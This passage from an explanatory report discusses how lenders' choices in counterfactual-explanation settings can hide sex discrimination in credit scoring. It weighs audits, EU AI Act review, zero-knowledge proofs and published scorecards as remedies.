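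Neither team tested such a standard, but the loan example shows that its effect would depend on its rules. If every lender had to use an income unit of 10 thousand and leave sex unlocked, the refused applicant's letter would mention sex. A standard written mainly to produce useful advice would probably lock sex, and no lender's letter would mention it. A bad standard would therefore hide the same information from every lender's applicants, although critics could challenge that one standard instead of each lender's choices.

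A standard formula can also give different results for lenders that use the same model. If the standard set the income unit to the median absolute deviation of applicants' incomes, a lender whose applicants have similar incomes might get a unit of 10 thousand and have to name sex. Another lender, whose applicants' incomes vary more, might get a unit of 15 thousand and have to name income instead.

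Requiring an exact search would remove the variation between seeds. It would also make false claims easier to refute, since a single closer counterfactual would prove that the reported one was not the nearest. But an exact search can leave out sex where a heuristic would include it. In the earlier case, NICE's explanation included both income and sex, while an exact search would have included only income and so told the applicant less.

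Exact search can also be too slow to be practical, as MACE's half-hour running times for tree-based models showed. A lender that stops the search early loses the guarantee that made the method attractive.

### Review by an outsider

An auditor can go beyond rerunning the stated procedure and question the specification itself. Hinns and colleagues recommend that auditors repeat the declared runs and then test how much the results depend on the seeds and other parts of the specification. In the loan example, allowing sex to vary or reducing the income unit from 15 thousand to 10 thousand would change the explanation from income to sex. The auditor would then know that the model uses sex and that the original specification kept this out of the explanation.

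Goethals and colleagues want such audits to be mandatory and done by auditors with no interest in the outcome. They note that a well-meaning provider might avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that a provider without public authority should make even that decision alone. A review would force the provider to justify its choice to someone else.

EU law supports some outside review. As amended in 2026, the AI Act lets bodies that enforce equality law and other fundamental rights obtain documentation kept under the Act. They request it from a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, which can get it from the system's provider or the organisation using it. But for credit scoring, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, to December 2027, so these bodies may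 have little to request before then.

Enforcement also depends on national authorities, which have been slow to appear. When FPF described the revised timeline in summer 2026, only five member states had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more notifications awaited final national decisions. BEUC wants people to be able to request an explanation first, then complain to a market surveillance authority if it suggests a violation. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse an explanation. These measures would help an applicant who suspects discrimination, but a carefully selected explanation gives her little reason to complain.

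Review by a regulator reduces the lender's loss of confidentiality. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled that a company can't withhold information from a person simply by calling it a trade secret. The company has to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under this procedure, a lender could show its formula to a regulator without giving it to competitors. The judgment rules out national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. It doesn't settle whether the lender must also disclose the explanation specification.

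Testing for discrimination may also require sensitive data that the lender doesn't hold. The 2026 amendment allows organisations, under strict conditions, to process specially protected data when necessary to detect and correct bias. According to FPF, this permission now covers AI systems that are not high-risk, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

The main weakness of outside review is that the reviewer depends on what the provider supplies. The experiments on detection showed that a provider can omit alternatives from its account or give an auditor false answers. Review therefore works better if the lender has already registered its model and specification.

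### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography could enforce that commitment without making the model public. A zero-knowledge proof lets a party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. The lender would first publish a hash of its model and specification. With each letter, it would send a proof that it had produced the explanation by applying the registered procedure to the registered model and the applicant's data. Software could check the proof on the applicant's behalf.

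The lender then couldn't change the seeds, the ranking rule or the model after seeing her result. But if the registered specification held sex fixed, the proof would only confirm that the lender had correctly run a procedure that could never produce an explanation involving a change of sex. A regulator would still need to inspect the specification, or the lender would have to publish it while keeping the model secret.

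The choice of what to prove therefore matters more than the cryptography. A regulator could require a proof that the model makes the same decision when only the applicant's sex changes. The lender could not prove this for the refused woman, because the model would have approved a man with her record. That failure would expose the problem without revealing how many points the model gives for income. But like any test that changes only sex, this proof would miss both the woman with an income of 30 thousand and discrimination through career breaks.

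Proofs also take much more computing than the original calculation. Proving that a counterfactual is valid involves running the model once, while proving that it is the nearest one requires the lender to prove that no closer profile would change the decision. A lender might have the computing power to produce the first kind of proof for every letter but not the second. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the applicant's data were accurate.

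### Models that people can read

Goethals and colleagues argue that simple, transparent models deserve more attention in high-stakes decisions because providers can easily manipulate explanations of complicated models. The lender's model is simple enough to publish in full. If the lender published it, the refused applicant would see immediately that men get extra points. She could also work out every counterfactual herself, so the lender's choice of which one to send would matter much less.

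Publishing the model therefore deals with both selection after the fact and a badly chosen specification, provided that the lender uses the published model. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used weighted-sum models, though mostly by custom, so the proposal is not radical for lending. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act limits how complicated a model may be.

Even a simple model needs an explanation. A three-line scorecard is easy to read, but one with 100 lines may be no more helpful than the complex formulas that the CJEU found insufficient. Lenders may also object that competitors could copy a published model and that applicants could tailor their answers to it. Lenders that use a simple model may lose accuracy too, since organisations often choose complicated models because they predict better. If the lender shows its scorecard only to a regulator, the scorecard stays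 secret, but the applicant again has to rely on someone else to notice the 0.6 points.

Even a public scorecard can be hard to interpret if it contains a proxy. Anyone could read a rule that gave points for never having taken a career break, but only people who knew that women take such breaks far more often than men would recognise it as possible sex discrimination.
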